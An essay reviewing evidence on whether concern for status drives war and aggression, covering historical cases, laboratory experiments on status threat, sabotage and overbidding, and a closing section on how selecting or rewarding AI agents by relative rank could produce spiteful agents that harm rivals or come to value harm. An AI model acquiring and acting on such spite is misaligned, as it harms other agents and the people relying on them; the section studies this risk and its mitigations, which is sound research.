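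Barnhart tested whether concern for a reputation for resolve drove the conquests by looking at states that had backed down in a dispute without losing territory. If it did, these states should also have tried to take land more often, but they didn't. However, a state trying to restore its reputation for resolve might stand firm in its next dispute instead of seizing territory. Barnhart cites research by Joseph Clare and Vesna Danilovic, who found that states with many rivals do start more disputes after backing down. Barnhart's test therefore shows that concern for resolve doesn't explain the conquests, but leaves open whether it explains other kinds of aggression.

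The two motives are also close in Barnhart's own theory, because she argues in her dissertation that humiliated states seek prestige to limit how much influence they would lose if others ranked them lower.

### Letters, targets and demands

Private documents separated the two motives best when they were written before the decision and explained the purpose of the action. The ambassador's letter about Tunisia meets both conditions. Sazonov's two statements do too, but they point to different motives, so one private remark is not enough. The field also uses fewer such sources than its claims require. In Wohlforth and colleagues, Kanti Bajpai counts fewer than twenty primary sources in the bibliography of Ward's book on rising powers, although Ward's argument depends on how angry people were at the denial of status. Bajpai suggests using memoirs, personal papers and the reports of foreign diplomats.

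The choice of target reveals most about an attacker's motives when the attacker had little strategic or economic reason to want it. France knew hardly anything about its part of the Congo, so strategy and profit are poor explanations for taking it. Korea mattered to Japan's safety, so a war over it reveals much less about Japan's motives.

Germany's demands for recognition, both over Morocco and at the Berlin conference, help distinguish the two motives. The strongest evidence for a status motive would be a government giving up a planned war because others offered it the rank it wanted, but that did not happen in any of these cases. The British treaty with Japan came closest to such an offer, and it did not prevent the war.

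Public rhetoric did not establish which motive was at work. Barnhart argues that historians overestimated the economic motives for empire because governments used economic arguments after a conquest to win over sceptical voters. A government that talks about markets may therefore be concerned with rank, and one that talks about honour may be concerned with security. A contributor to ISSF's roundtable on her later book finds all its themes in Russia's justification for invading Ukraine in 2022, including the complaint that the West had expanded into Russia's sphere of influence. A government could make that complaint because it felt either demoted or threatened.

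## Experiments on threatened status and escalation

A government whose rank is under threat usually has other troubles, such as a stronger rival or an angry public, and historians can't always tell from the records which of them made it fight. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random whose status to threaten. If those people behave differently from the rest, the threat is the likely cause. But the participants are individuals, not governments, and they risk a few dollars at most.

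### Officials in a losing war

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) tested 77 people from the Senior Executive Fellows programme at the Harvard Kennedy School. Most were senior American civil servants or military officers, typically colonels or the equivalent, and the services often send people they are considering for promotion to general or admiral. He compared them with 64 Boston-area adults of similar age, sex and education. Only the Boston group received a $5 show-up fee, because the researchers had heard that so small a sum would insult the officials.

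Renshon randomly assigned each person to write one of three short essays. The first group imagined something at work that might lower their status among their colleagues, and described their worry before any loss had happened. The second group imagined gaining status, and the third described a typical day.

As intended, people who wrote about losing status reported feeling less respected, powerful and influential than those who wrote about a typical day. The difference was about half a standard deviation, judging by the test statistic and group sizes. The two groups also differed significantly in how much they said they valued status, which matched earlier work by Pettit and colleagues, who devised the essay task. The essay about gaining status had no clear effect on people's feelings.

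Everyone then played the "Island Game". Each player started with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each, or $10 in all. On each turn a player could stop and keep the value of the remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to capture more land. Taking the whole island would win $200. The players thought they might be facing another person, but the opponent was a computer. Renshon had set the odds so that every round left the player worse off, and nobody won the $200.

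Players who had written about losing status spent more on average than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clear difference appeared when Renshon compared players by power, measured in three ways: whether they belonged to the group of officials, how many people they had managed, and how powerful they felt in daily life. Less powerful players spent significantly more than powerful ones after writing about losing status, but about the same after writing the neutral essay.

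The average can hide opposite effects in two groups. Suppose everyone spends $5 after the neutral essay, but after the threatening one, people with little power spend $7 and people with a lot of power spend $4. If the two groups are equal in size, the average rises only to $5.50, a difference that is hard to tell from chance among 141 people split three ways.

Renshon's conclusion that concern for status caused people to commit more to a failing course of action is too broad, because his evidence for it comes from the less powerful participants. He also did not assign power at random, so officials may stay calm under threat because of their training or temperament rather than their authority. He did, however, adjust for anxiety, mood, military service and several other traits.

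Renshon's main models hold constant the number of rounds each person played, so that people who kept playing for fun would not distort the result. But refusing to leave is a large part of escalation, and he found no significant effect of the essays on how many rounds people played. The result is therefore mostly about how many soldiers people spent over a given number of rounds. The pattern remained when he stopped adjusting for rounds and dropped a few players who had gone on far longer than the rest, one of them for 63 rounds. The simple comparison between officials and the Boston group was the most sensitive to this change.

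### Persistence is not attack

The Island Game measures escalation of commitment, or putting more resources into a failing course of action. The game began with a war under way, so players did not decide whether to start one. Their soldiers also took nothing from any real person. In other experiments, people can pay to destroy a rival's earnings, which is much closer to an attack.

The game is therefore better evidence about why governments keep fighting than about why they start. Renshon's example is Vietnam, where Richard Nixon found it extremely difficult to halt the American commitment even though he had campaigned on cutting losses. In Levy and colleagues, Kathleen Powers mentions another case from Renshon's book, Gamal Abdel Nasser's decision to deepen Egypt's involvement in Yemen. Whatever started a war, a threat to status can prolong it until the losses far exceed the value of the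 stakes.

The game gave players little direct reason to protect a reputation for resolve, since each faced only one opponent, who was anonymous. The essays could still have raised that concern, because someone who imagines losing status at work may also imagine looking weak. The players could also talk afterwards, and Renshon reports that they were fiercely competitive and kept asking one another who had won. The officials were attending the same course, so some may have wanted to avoid looking like quitters in front of their colleagues.

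The experiment does not show how the threat changed people's behaviour. Renshon suggests that it could have made them value status more, left them less able to think clearly, or made them think like people facing losses, who tend to gamble to win everything back. In the abstract of his 2012 dissertation, he called negative emotions "a key pathway", but in the article, three years later, he mentions emotions only as another possibility.

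### Imagined confrontations

The best-known experiments on status and aggression asked people how they would react to an insult. In *Aggress to Impress* (2009), Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues first asked 153 students about the last time they had confronted someone of their own sex. About 48 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women chose "status/reputation" as the main reason, which the questionnaire illustrated with "I was insulted; I was defending honor." Someone who hit back to keep others from picking on him would have chosen it too, so we can't tell from the answers whether people cared about status or about a reputation for resolve.

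The researchers then ran three experiments. Students first read a story of about 700 words and imagined themselves in it. In the status story, they start a prestigious job and learn they are competing with two colleagues of their own sex. The boss will fire one of the three and promote another to a corner office with a large bonus. In the control story, they look for a lost wallet at home.

Next, the students imagined that an acquaintance of their own sex spilled a drink on them at a party and didn't apologise. In the third experiment, the acquaintance instead carelessly flicked a cigarette towards them or onto their jacket. The students rated from 1 to 9 how likely they would be to respond with direct aggression, which meant hitting, pushing, insulting or squaring up to the person. They also rated indirect aggression, such as spreading an embarrassing secret or keeping the person out of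 a social group.

| Experiment | Students | Men's direct aggression after the status story | Women's direct aggression | Women's indirect aggression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 178 | Higher (2.6% of variation) | No clear change | Higher (2.5%) |
| 2 | 313 | Higher (1.0%) | No clear change | Higher (1.2%) |
| 3 | 352 | Higher (2.4%) | No clear change | Higher (1.2%) |

The percentages show roughly how much of the variation in the students' answers is explained by the status story. The effects are small. In the third experiment, for example, women's average rating for indirect aggression rose from 3.77 to 4.43 on the nine-point scale. Men's indirect aggression did not change in any of the experiments.

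In the second experiment, the researchers specified who was watching. The status story made men more aggressive whether the onlookers were men or women. A story about a promising romance did so only when the onlookers were men. The researchers argue that men who want to attract a partner hold back in front of women, and that aggression is meant to impress other men. Every version had onlookers, so the experiment doesn't show that men need an audience to become more aggressive.

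The third experiment added a story about competing for scarce jobs in a recession. It made women more directly aggressive, which the status story never did, and may have made men slightly more so. When the same story mentioned a spouse and a small child, neither sex became more aggressive. Griskevicius and colleagues see this as evidence that people weigh the risks of a fight, since a parent has more to lose from being injured.

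The recession story also makes the status result harder to interpret. If competing for a scarce job can raise aggression, some of the status story's effect may come from competition itself, or from the bonus and the threat of dismissal. In a separate group of students, the status story raised the desire for status from about 2 to 6.4 on a nine-point scale, but it raised the desire to compete almost as much. Anger is a less likely explanation, because readers of the status story reported slightly less anger and frustration than readers of the wallet story.

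These experiments only asked people to predict what they would do at a party, and those predictions may be wrong. A man who has just imagined competing for a promotion may only want to describe himself as tough. Most students had been in such a situation, and 43 per cent of men said they had reacted with direct aggression the last time. That makes the scene realistic, but it doesn't show that a status motive changes what people do.

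### How well the results might replicate

Both Renshon and Griskevicius and colleagues relied on priming, in which an experimenter prompts participants to think of an idea and then measures its effect on an apparently unrelated task. Many well-known priming results have failed to replicate. In the most relevant case, earlier studies had reported that romantic primes made men spend and gamble more. David Shanks and colleagues (2015), in *Romance, Risk, and Replication*, tried to reproduce those effects in eight studies with more than 1,600 participants, and none succeeded.

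They did not test status stories or aggression, so their failure casts doubt on the method more than on this result. Griskevicius and colleagues also obtained the main result for men three times. But all three samples were students at a large state university, and the statistical test was lenient. The researchers assigned four of the usual five percentage points of error to the direction they had predicted. This gave a p-value of 0.049 for men in the second experiment, just under the usual limit of 0.05. An ordinary two-sided test of the same figures gives about 0.08. The results for men in the first and third experiments are below 0.05 on either test.

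Renshon's essays are less open to this doubt in one respect, because he checked that they changed how participants felt about their own status. The step from those feelings to spending in the game most needs repeating, ideally with a larger sample and a limit on the number of rounds, which Renshon recommends for future versions of the game.

### Power without recognition

The officials' steadiness is a problem for Renshon's theory of status deficits. If power protects people against threats to their status, states with far more power than recognition should be among the calmest.

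Other research on individuals suggests the opposite. Anicich and colleagues (2016) studied people who have power without status, such as someone who controls others' work but whom nobody respects, and concluded that this combination produces conflict between people. Such a person is the closest office equivalent of a strong state that others slight. Renshon also cites earlier work that describes power without status as highly unpleasant.

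Both findings can be right. The officials in Renshon's experiment presumably had considerable respect as well as authority, and they only imagined losing some of that respect. A person who has authority but already lacks respect has a standing grievance and the means to act on it. The outcomes also differ, since one is whether people refuse to waste soldiers in a game and the other is how well they treat colleagues. The finding on power without status is more relevant to the theory of status deficits because it concerns the combination that the theory describes.

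### From individuals to governments

Renshon relies on social identity theory to connect individuals with states. If leaders identify with their country, they should feel a threat to its rank much as they would a threat to their own. He accepts that they may feel it less strongly. If so, his experiment overstates the effect on a leader whose personal status is safe.

Selection is a bigger difficulty, because the people who decide on war have usually spent years in authority, and the threat affected such people least. Renshon replies that power is relative, so the leader of a declining country may feel weak despite commanding an army. He suggests that worries about power could explain why Kaiser Wilhelm II was so preoccupied with status when Germany's position was strong. He also suggests that Chinese leaders have shown restraint because their country's rise makes them feel powerful.

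These explanations are too easy to adjust to fit each case. Germany was rising in the Kaiser's time, and so was China when Renshon wrote, yet he explains Germany's behavior by a feeling of weakness and China's by a feeling of strength. Testing the idea would require evidence of leaders' sense of their own power other than their reaction to the threat, such as private assessments written before a crisis.

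Selection could also work the other way. Kathleen Powers notes that in Renshon's experiments, people high in "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy between groups, escalated more when their status was threatened. If such people are also more likely to seek high office, governments may contain a larger share of them than a sample from Boston does. Powers cites Renshon's descriptions of the Kaiser and of Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis, as fixated on their personal prestige. She admits that these descriptions hardly prove how either man would have scored on a psychological scale.

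Renshon's players decided alone, whereas presidents have advisers, legislatures and rivals who can argue for stopping. But groups do not always stop escalation. Renshon cites research in which people who took over a failing project kept investing to justify their predecessors' choices, so even a new government may continue a losing war.

Renshon argues that adding moderate payments to an experiment changes behaviour more than raising existing payments. That evidence comes from sums experimenters can afford, so it gives some reason to trust a $10 game over a hypothetical one, but little reason to think that people treat soldiers' lives as they treat 10-cent tokens. When leaders fight, the lives and money lost are also mostly other people's, whereas the players lost their own money.

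### What voters punish

Voters could give a government a status motive even if its leader has none. A president who cares only about re-election has reason to defend the country's rank if citizens blame him for losing it. Ryan Powers and Renshon (2023), in *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders*, conclude that they do, and that the public punishes presidents for incidents that reduce national status. (Ryan Powers is not the reviewer of Renshon's book.)

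Politicians can also raise the pressure themselves. *Status Threat, Campaign Rhetoric, and US Foreign Policy* (Schulman 2025) reports two survey experiments supporting the claim that campaign warnings about national status significantly increase the public's expectation of action. In 1960 John F. Kennedy presented space exploration as a contest for American standing, and as president he faced pressure to act on it. His rhetoric led to the building of rockets, but the same kind of rhetoric could commit a leader to a war.

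Many Americans connect their identity with their country's rank. In the supplement to Schulman's article, 64 per cent of respondents said that believing the United States is the greatest country in the world is somewhat or very important to considering oneself American, and 66 per cent said the same of believing that it ought to be the world leader. More respondents gave that rating to individual freedom (94 per cent) and democracy (88 per cent). These answers don't show how much people would give up for their country's rank.

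In a paper on international status and national pride, Ward warns that psychologists' findings about how people care about their groups' status may not carry over to international politics. This worry seems fair when researchers infer citizens' feelings from laboratory groups, but it applies less to surveys that ask citizens directly about their own country.

Surveys face a different problem, because an event that lowers a country's status often makes it look irresolute too. According to *Is There a Trump Effect?*, earlier research consistently finds that people of any party disapprove of leaders who jeopardise the country's reputation for credibility and resolve. Its own experiment, run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats would punish Donald Trump equally for issuing a threat and backing down. If a survey describes a foreign humiliation and the president's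 approval falls, respondents may therefore be reacting to the loss of status, the apparent lack of resolve, or both.

### Changing status without changing resolve

None of these experiments changed participants' status while holding their reputation for resolve fixed. Renshon came closest by leaving out later opponents, but the essays he used could have made participants worry about looking weak.

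A better design would let the experimenter vary rank and future disputes separately. Suppose six strangers take a general-knowledge quiz, and the experimenter announces their ranking. Each then receives a demand for $2 from an outsider, and refusing leads to a clash that costs $3. The other five will see whether that person pays but will never bargain with him or her.

The experimenter would randomly vary two things. For half the participants, the ranking is final, while for the other half, the group votes on a new ranking after seeing how they responded. Separately, half know that this is their last dispute, and half know that three more outsiders will see their response before deciding whether to demand $2 as well.

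| | Ranking is final | Group will vote on a new ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No later disputes | Neither motive gives a reason to refuse | Only concern for rank gives a reason to refuse |
| Three later outsiders are watching | Only concern for a reputation for resolve gives a reason to refuse | Both motives give a reason to refuse |

When three outsiders are watching, refusing to pay saves money if it deters all of them, because one clash costs $3 and four payments cost $8. When no disputes will follow, refusing costs $1 more than paying. If people in this second situation refused more often when the group was about to vote, the difference would be good evidence that they were fighting for rank.

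The experimenter would also have to ask participants what they thought would impress the group. People who want a higher rank will still pay if they think the others would regard a clash as foolish, so a lack of refusals wouldn't show that participants didn't care about rank. A second test could guarantee some participants a place in the ranking if they paid the $2. Those who would otherwise have refused for the sake of rank should then pay.

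A survey could apply the same idea to countries. Respondents would read one of two versions of a news story, in which the United States either lost the leadership of an international body to a rival or kept it. Both versions would say that foreign governments remained certain the United States would defend its allies and interests. After checking that both groups believed this, researchers could compare their support for the president and for using force.

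## Experiments on rank, sabotage and overspending

Economists have run several experiments in which a higher rank earns no money and the players never face one another in a later dispute. If people still pay to move up or to push somebody else down, concern for a reputation for resolve is unlikely to be the reason. Anger at unfair treatment or confusion about the game could still explain their choices.

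### Paying for a rank that earns nothing

For *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon to decode numbers into letters, a task they chose because it was dull. The students worked in groups of three for ten two-minute rounds, with new partners each round. Everyone received €1 a round regardless of output and could read a magazine instead of working.

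In the baseline treatment, students saw only their own scores. In the ranking treatment, they also saw their partners' scores and who had come first and last. In two more treatments, students could pay to change the ranking after each round. Those in the redemption treatment could add up to 20 units to their own score, and those in the sabotage treatment could take up to 20 units off each partner's. Each unit cost 5 cents, and neither purchase affected anyone else's pay. In some sessions, the screen also showed a gold medal for the top scorer and a donkey hat for the bottom one.

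| Treatment | Bought in a given round | Bought at least once in ten rounds | Average purchase by buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redemption, no symbols | 15.3% | 35.0% | 5.6 units (28 cents) |
| Redemption, medal and hat | 15.2% | 41.3% | 5.1 units (26 cents) |
| Sabotage, no symbols | 6.9% | 34.7% | 4.0 units (20 cents) |
| Sabotage, medal and hat | 13.8% | 51.4% | 5.1 units (26 cents) |

Averaged over all the students, including those who bought nothing, spending came to between 2 and 5 cents a round.

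Students mostly sabotaged the partner one place above them or one with the same score, which boredom doesn't explain well. They also sabotaged more after being sabotaged in the previous round. They had new partners by then and never learned who was responsible, so some of the sabotage was revenge on the wrong people.

Knowing their rank also made students work harder. They averaged 28.8 correct answers a round in the ranking treatment without symbols, compared with 23.2 in the baseline. When sabotage was possible, the average fell to 25.5 before subtracting the damage from sabotage and 25.1 after, so most of the loss came from students doing less work.

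Saboteurs stayed anonymous, so they couldn't gain a reputation for being dangerous to cross. But students could gain a reputation for being good at the task, because each new partner saw how often they had come first or last. The experiment therefore can't separate private pleasure in being ahead from the wish for others to see it. The medal and hat roughly doubled the rate of sabotage per round, which suggests that display matters, but they had no such effect on redemption, and rank was public even without them.

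### Destroying other people's money

Victims of sabotage in that experiment lost only their rank. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let people destroy one another's real earnings. Their 116 participants, mostly students at Warwick, sat behind screens in groups of four and made bets for ten rounds. Everyone knew that two people in each group, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received larger sums to bet with and a further gift at the end. By then the favoured players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6.

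Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the session. The decision was anonymous, and nobody could make money from it. Even so, 62.5 per cent of players destroyed something, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings.

The share of players who destroyed money was not significantly lower at a price of 25p, though Zizzo and Oswald had expected that price to put most people off. The average amount destroyed did fall, from about £5.60 to £3.10. Players facing the 25p price gave up about 15 per cent of their own earnings. Confusion explains little of this, since 58 per cent of the players who had heard the rules explained aloud and showed in a questionnaire that they understood them still destroyed money.

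These players may have wanted a higher rank or resented the gifts. Suppose four players hold £12, £10, £7 and £5, the two richest are the favoured ones, and destroying a pound costs 10p. The poorest player can escape last place by destroying just over £2 of the third player's money, for a little over 20p. If he is angry about the gifts, he might instead destroy £4 of each favoured player's money, which would cost him 80p and leave him last.

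Most players who destroyed money took at least as much from richer players as from poorer ones. Anger could explain this, but so could a desire to come first, since that requires reducing the richest rival's money the most.

The source of the money is more informative. To someone who wants rank, a pound that a rival won by betting is as much of an obstacle as a pound the rival received as a gift. But the players who had received no gift destroyed gift money much more readily than winnings, which suggests anger. Zizzo and Oswald admit that nearly all the rich players had also been favoured, so they couldn't cleanly separate the effects of wealth and favoured treatment. They report that Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, varied wealth and fairness separately and found more hostility when the advantage was unfair.

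Favoured players, by contrast, destroyed gifts no more heavily than winnings. Some seem to have expected an attack and struck first. One wrote of the other players, "So I fried them first." In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decision. Almost half of the players still chose to destroy money, so fear of attack explains at most part of the destruction.

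Money-burning is therefore better evidence of anger at undeserved gains than of a desire for rank. That anger is partly consistent with the status explanation of war, in which dissatisfied states believe they deserve a higher rank. But a state that only wanted to punish an undeserved advantage could be satisfied without rising itself.

### Bidding for a prize worth nothing

Overspending in contests is a simpler sign of a wish to win. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of Tullock's contest. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the model predicts, and the median excess was 72 per cent. With two players and a prize of 100, that excess would raise each player's spending from the predicted 25 to 43, or 86 in total. With four players, the total would be 129, more than the prize itself.

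Sheremeta tested directly whether people valued winning itself. After 30 rounds of a four-player contest for a prize of 120, he asked participants to bid once more for a prize of zero, making clear that they would have to pay their bids. More than 40 per cent bid above zero. Those who bid more in this round also tended to bid more for the prize of 120.

Sheremeta repeated the test with 184 students in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (Sheremeta 2016). The students competed in anonymous pairs for $8. The model predicts bids of $2, but the average was $3.62, and 79.3 per cent of bids were above $2. In the contest for $0, where students could gain only the knowledge that they had beaten a stranger, 46.7 per cent still paid. This is some of the separate evidence needed to support the model's status prize, *S*.

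*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) estimates how large such a prize would have to be. Three players competing for 240 spent about 80 each, compared with the model's prediction of 53. Winning would have to be worth another 120 to them, half the value of the prize money, to explain this spending. The estimate attributes all the extra spending to the wish to win, so it is best read as an upper limit. The paper also warns that letting the value of winning vary with a player's role would be "too cheap an explanation".

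### Mistakes and spare money

Some overspending comes from confusion. Participants in these contests usually receive money to bid with, and someone who bids at random will bid more when the limit is higher. In one of the experiments in Sheremeta's review, the model predicted bids of 22.5. Participants with 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, and those with 40 bid 21.0. Random bids would have averaged 30 and 20 respectively. If a wish to win had been the main cause, the participants with 40 should have overspent too, since most of them could have bid well above 22.5.

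In another experiment that he reviews, overbidding rose with the number of players, from 30 per cent above the predicted bid with two players to 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine. Mistakes would produce this pattern, because the predicted bid falls as players join while random bids stay the same.

Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the same 30 studies. They found that overspending first rises with the money participants receive and then falls, and they estimate that it peaks when participants receive about 1.4 times the value of the prize. They suggest that people with more than that feel rich and care less about winning. Overspending was also higher when people played only once, which Chowdhury and Marini attribute to inexperience, but all seven results from one-round games came from the United States.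 They concede that their reanalysis is not a proper meta-analysis.

Practice does not always reduce overspending. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, cite laboratory versions of a siege and a tug-of-war in which the gap between actual and predicted spending did not shrink over time. But they also report that people do not necessarily overspend in rank-order tournaments, or in two-player contests that the higher bidder is certain to win. If a general desire to beat other people caused overspending, people should overspend in those contests too.

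People may also be careless with money an experimenter has just given them. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* reports that overbidding fell by 11 to 16 per cent when participants had to earn the money first. Much of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for demographic differences such as gender and religiosity.

In his 2016 experiment, Sheremeta compared several explanations for overspending in the same people. The best predictor was a test of impulsiveness with three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who got all three puzzles wrong bid $4.38 on average, and those who got all three right bid $2.56. Once he controlled for this test, bids for the $0 prize no longer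 significantly predicted bids for the $8 prize.

Sheremeta concludes that impulsive behaviour is the main cause of overspending. That may be right, but the students could still have wanted to win. Impulsive students may have acted on that wish without considering how much they were spending, and even the most careful students bid 28 per cent more than the model predicts. The 40 to 47 per cent who bid when the prize was zero are probably an overestimate of how many wanted to win for its own sake. Students who understood the contest less well bid somewhat more in that test, and some may have bid because the experimenter seemed to expect it.

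The evidence so far doesn't support the prediction that people who overspend to impress will spend more when they are more visible. Mago and colleagues, whose work Sheremeta reviews, found that contestants spent less when they saw photographs of one another, perhaps because opponents seemed less like strangers. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) finds that total bids in a two-stage contest for a money prize were broadly similar whether players received feedback about rank or other kinds of feedback. About 10 per cent of players' total bids exceeded the value of the prize, which the paper connects with reluctance to abandon money already spent. However, the photographs identified contestants without showing their rank, and neither experiment tests what happens when a private ranking becomes public.

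### From small stakes to violence

In the experiments where money could buy only rank or a win, between a third and a half of participants paid at least once. The French students who paid gave up 20 to 28 per cent of their wage for the round, but that was less than 30 cents. Charness and colleagues argue that if people sabotage one another for such low stakes, they are likely to do it more for higher ones. That would follow if only the reward rose, but a war also costs more. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, people destroyed less money when destroying it became more expensive.

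The amounts people paid also indicate how strong the rivalry in these experiments was. Someone who pays 25p to destroy a pound of a rival's money must value that loss at least a quarter as much as gaining a pound, so θ, the relative-payoff weight, is at least 0.25. In the earlier bargaining example, a θ of 0.25 on both sides would narrow the range of acceptable settlements from 0.20 to 0.12, so a settlement would still be possible. No player in that experiment could pay a pound to destroy a pound. Doing so would have shown a θ of at least 1, which on both sides would eliminate the range.

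The estimate from the three-player contest supports a similar conclusion. If winning itself is worth half as much as the material prize, two rivals competing for a prize of 100 would together spend 75, still less than the prize. Governments may value rank highly enough to spend more than the prize is worth, but these experiments provide no evidence that they do.

Overspending in a contest is also not the same as aggression. In one experiment that Sheremeta reviews, women bid 25 per cent more than men, although men commit most violence. The players also faced no physical danger, and the rules usually prevented them from negotiating. When players could talk to each other first, they usually agreed to bid almost nothing. In other experiments, they often let a coin toss decide who got the prize, even when the loser was free to ignore the result. Powell sees that freedom as the difficulty with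 lotteries between states.

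## Training AI agents on relative performance

If the people in those experiments wanted rank, they wanted it before the experiments began. Developers of AI agents (programs that choose actions to reach a goal) decide what an agent competes for and which versions to keep, so they could create a wish for rank by accident.

Developers can select agents by rank, for example by keeping the ten best of a hundred and deleting the rest, even if each agent worked alone. They can also reward an agent for its rank or its lead over rivals, so that a rival's loss counts as its own gain. An agent would have something like a status motive only if it also valued rank outside training, where nobody rewards it. Neither practice necessarily produces that motive, just as breeding the fastest racehorses produces faster horses whether or not they care about winning.

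### How agents compete in training

In self-play, an agent competes with itself. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of two-player games such as noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker. The winning side received 1 and the losing side −1, or both received 0 for a draw. Because moving first can be an advantage, the training algorithm compared each result with the average for that side, then made moves that led to better-than-average results more likely. The updated model then played itself again. This reward is entirely relative, but the model has no lasting rival because it plays both sides.

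League training widens the pool of opponents to include earlier versions of the agent and other agents that specialise in finding its weaknesses. Developers often track progress with Elo ratings, a system from chess. An agent rated *D* points above its opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game on average, or about 0.64 with a lead of 100 points. Under a common version of the rule, an agent with that lead would gain about 12 points for a win and lose about 20 for a defeat, and its opponent's rating would change by the opposite amount. Developers select agents by rank when they use these ratings to decide which agents to keep, but not when they only publish them as a measurement.

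In population-based training, many agents train in parallel, and the developer periodically replaces weak performers with copies of strong ones, slightly changing settings such as how fast each copy learns. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites the method's use in Capture the Flag, a team video game. If the agents' scores come from playing one another, an agent can keep its place by lowering another agent's score.

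An audience can also decide which agent wins. Two agents each write a message, readers choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains on the winning message.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, compares a single model's answers with each other, so despite its name it is not a contest between agents. The model produces several answers to one question, and the algorithm scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

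These scores estimate each answer's advantage, which is how much better it is than the model's usual answer to that question. All eight answers come from the same model, and none can affect another's reward, so sabotage would gain nothing. If all eight are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a contest for rank would still place some below others.

GRPO can still train an agent for a real contest if the reward comes from beating an opponent. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model play each starting position eight times against a different model's team. The model was competing with that team, and GRPO compared the eight games only to identify which had gone unusually well.

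### When selection favours spite

Spite means accepting a cost to oneself in order to impose a loss on another. In the late 1980s the economist Mark Schaffer showed that selection can favour it in a small population. Suppose *n* agents have equal scores, and one of them pays *c* to impose a loss of *h* on one rival. The average score of the others falls by *h*/(*n* − 1), so the agent's score relative to that average changes by

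*h*/(*n* − 1) − *c*.

Spite raises an agent's score relative to the average of the others when *h*/(*n* − 1) is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *h* is 3, the spiteful agent gains 2 on that average with two agents, 0.5 with three and nothing with four. With 101 agents, it loses 0.97.

Spite can remain advantageous as it spreads. The article *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* explains that this requires the harm to fall disproportionately on individuals who are not spiteful. A small population meets this condition automatically if each spiteful agent picks a victim at random. Any spiteful agent might attack a peaceful one, but a spiteful agent never attacks itself, so it suffers *h*/(*n* − 1) less harm on average than a peaceful agent, however many agents are spiteful. In the two-agent example, selection therefore makes both agents spiteful, and each ends up 4 points worse off than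 if neither were.

*Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) gives the general condition for two-player games. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, a strategy *x*\* is stable in a finite population when

π(*x*\*, *x*) ≥ π(*x*, *x*\*) for every strategy *x*.

Spite passes this test in the example, because a spiteful agent earns −1 while its peaceful opponent earns −3. Schaffer also showed that these stable strategies match the equilibria of a game in which each player's payoff is its lead over the other. Selection can therefore produce agents that act as though the relative-payoff weight, θ, were 1, even if no developer rewarded them for being ahead.

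A large population does not remove the incentive for spite if selection compares only the two agents that have just met. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model of this kind by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz. Spite then gives an agent an advantage whenever *h* exceeds *c*, even among 101 agents, because the agent is compared only with its victim. A developer who runs knockout matches between pairs creates the same incentive. A developer who keeps every agent above a fixed score does not, since losing *c* only brings an agent closer to deletion.

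Human designers who enter programs in a tournament can face the same incentive. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which programs can sometimes secretly take 100 points away from an opponent without losing any themselves. If the prize depends on rank, a program should always take the points away. The benefit of harming a random opponent shrinks as more programs enter, but if only two have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, their matches are effectively zero-sum.

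Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Programs in group A play only those in group B, and the organiser ranks each group separately, so no program competes for rank with an opponent it can harm. Each program meets only about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable. Outsiders could also merge the two lists into one ranking, which would restore the incentive for spite. A developer who runs population-based training in private could use the same split without worrying about outsiders merging the lists.

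### From harmful behaviour to a harmful goal

An agent that harms rivals because doing so wins a particular game may have no interest in harming anyone elsewhere. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider how training could nevertheless produce an agent that values harm for its own sake. They suggest four routes:

1. **Commitment.** Other agents give way to one that they expect to fight at any cost, so training rewards a real willingness to do so.
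2. **A direct link with reward.** If only the highest scorer survives, "lower the others' scores" is a goal that leads to high reward.
3. **Imitation.** An agent that learns from people who retaliate at their own expense may acquire their vengefulness.
4. **Other errors of generalisation.** An agent may learn to threaten extreme punishment in a game where everyone cooperates. It never has to carry out the threat, so training never corrects it.

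The first route has more to do with a reputation for resolve than with rank, because spite helps the agent there by changing what opponents expect. The second is closest to the evolutionary argument. But an agent could earn the same reward by learning the narrower goal of winning the game it is trained on, and Macé and colleagues present no experiment on which goal it would learn. They say it is very unclear how an AI's goals will relate to its training environment. They still recommend selecting agents on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. These precautions seem sensible where they have little downside.

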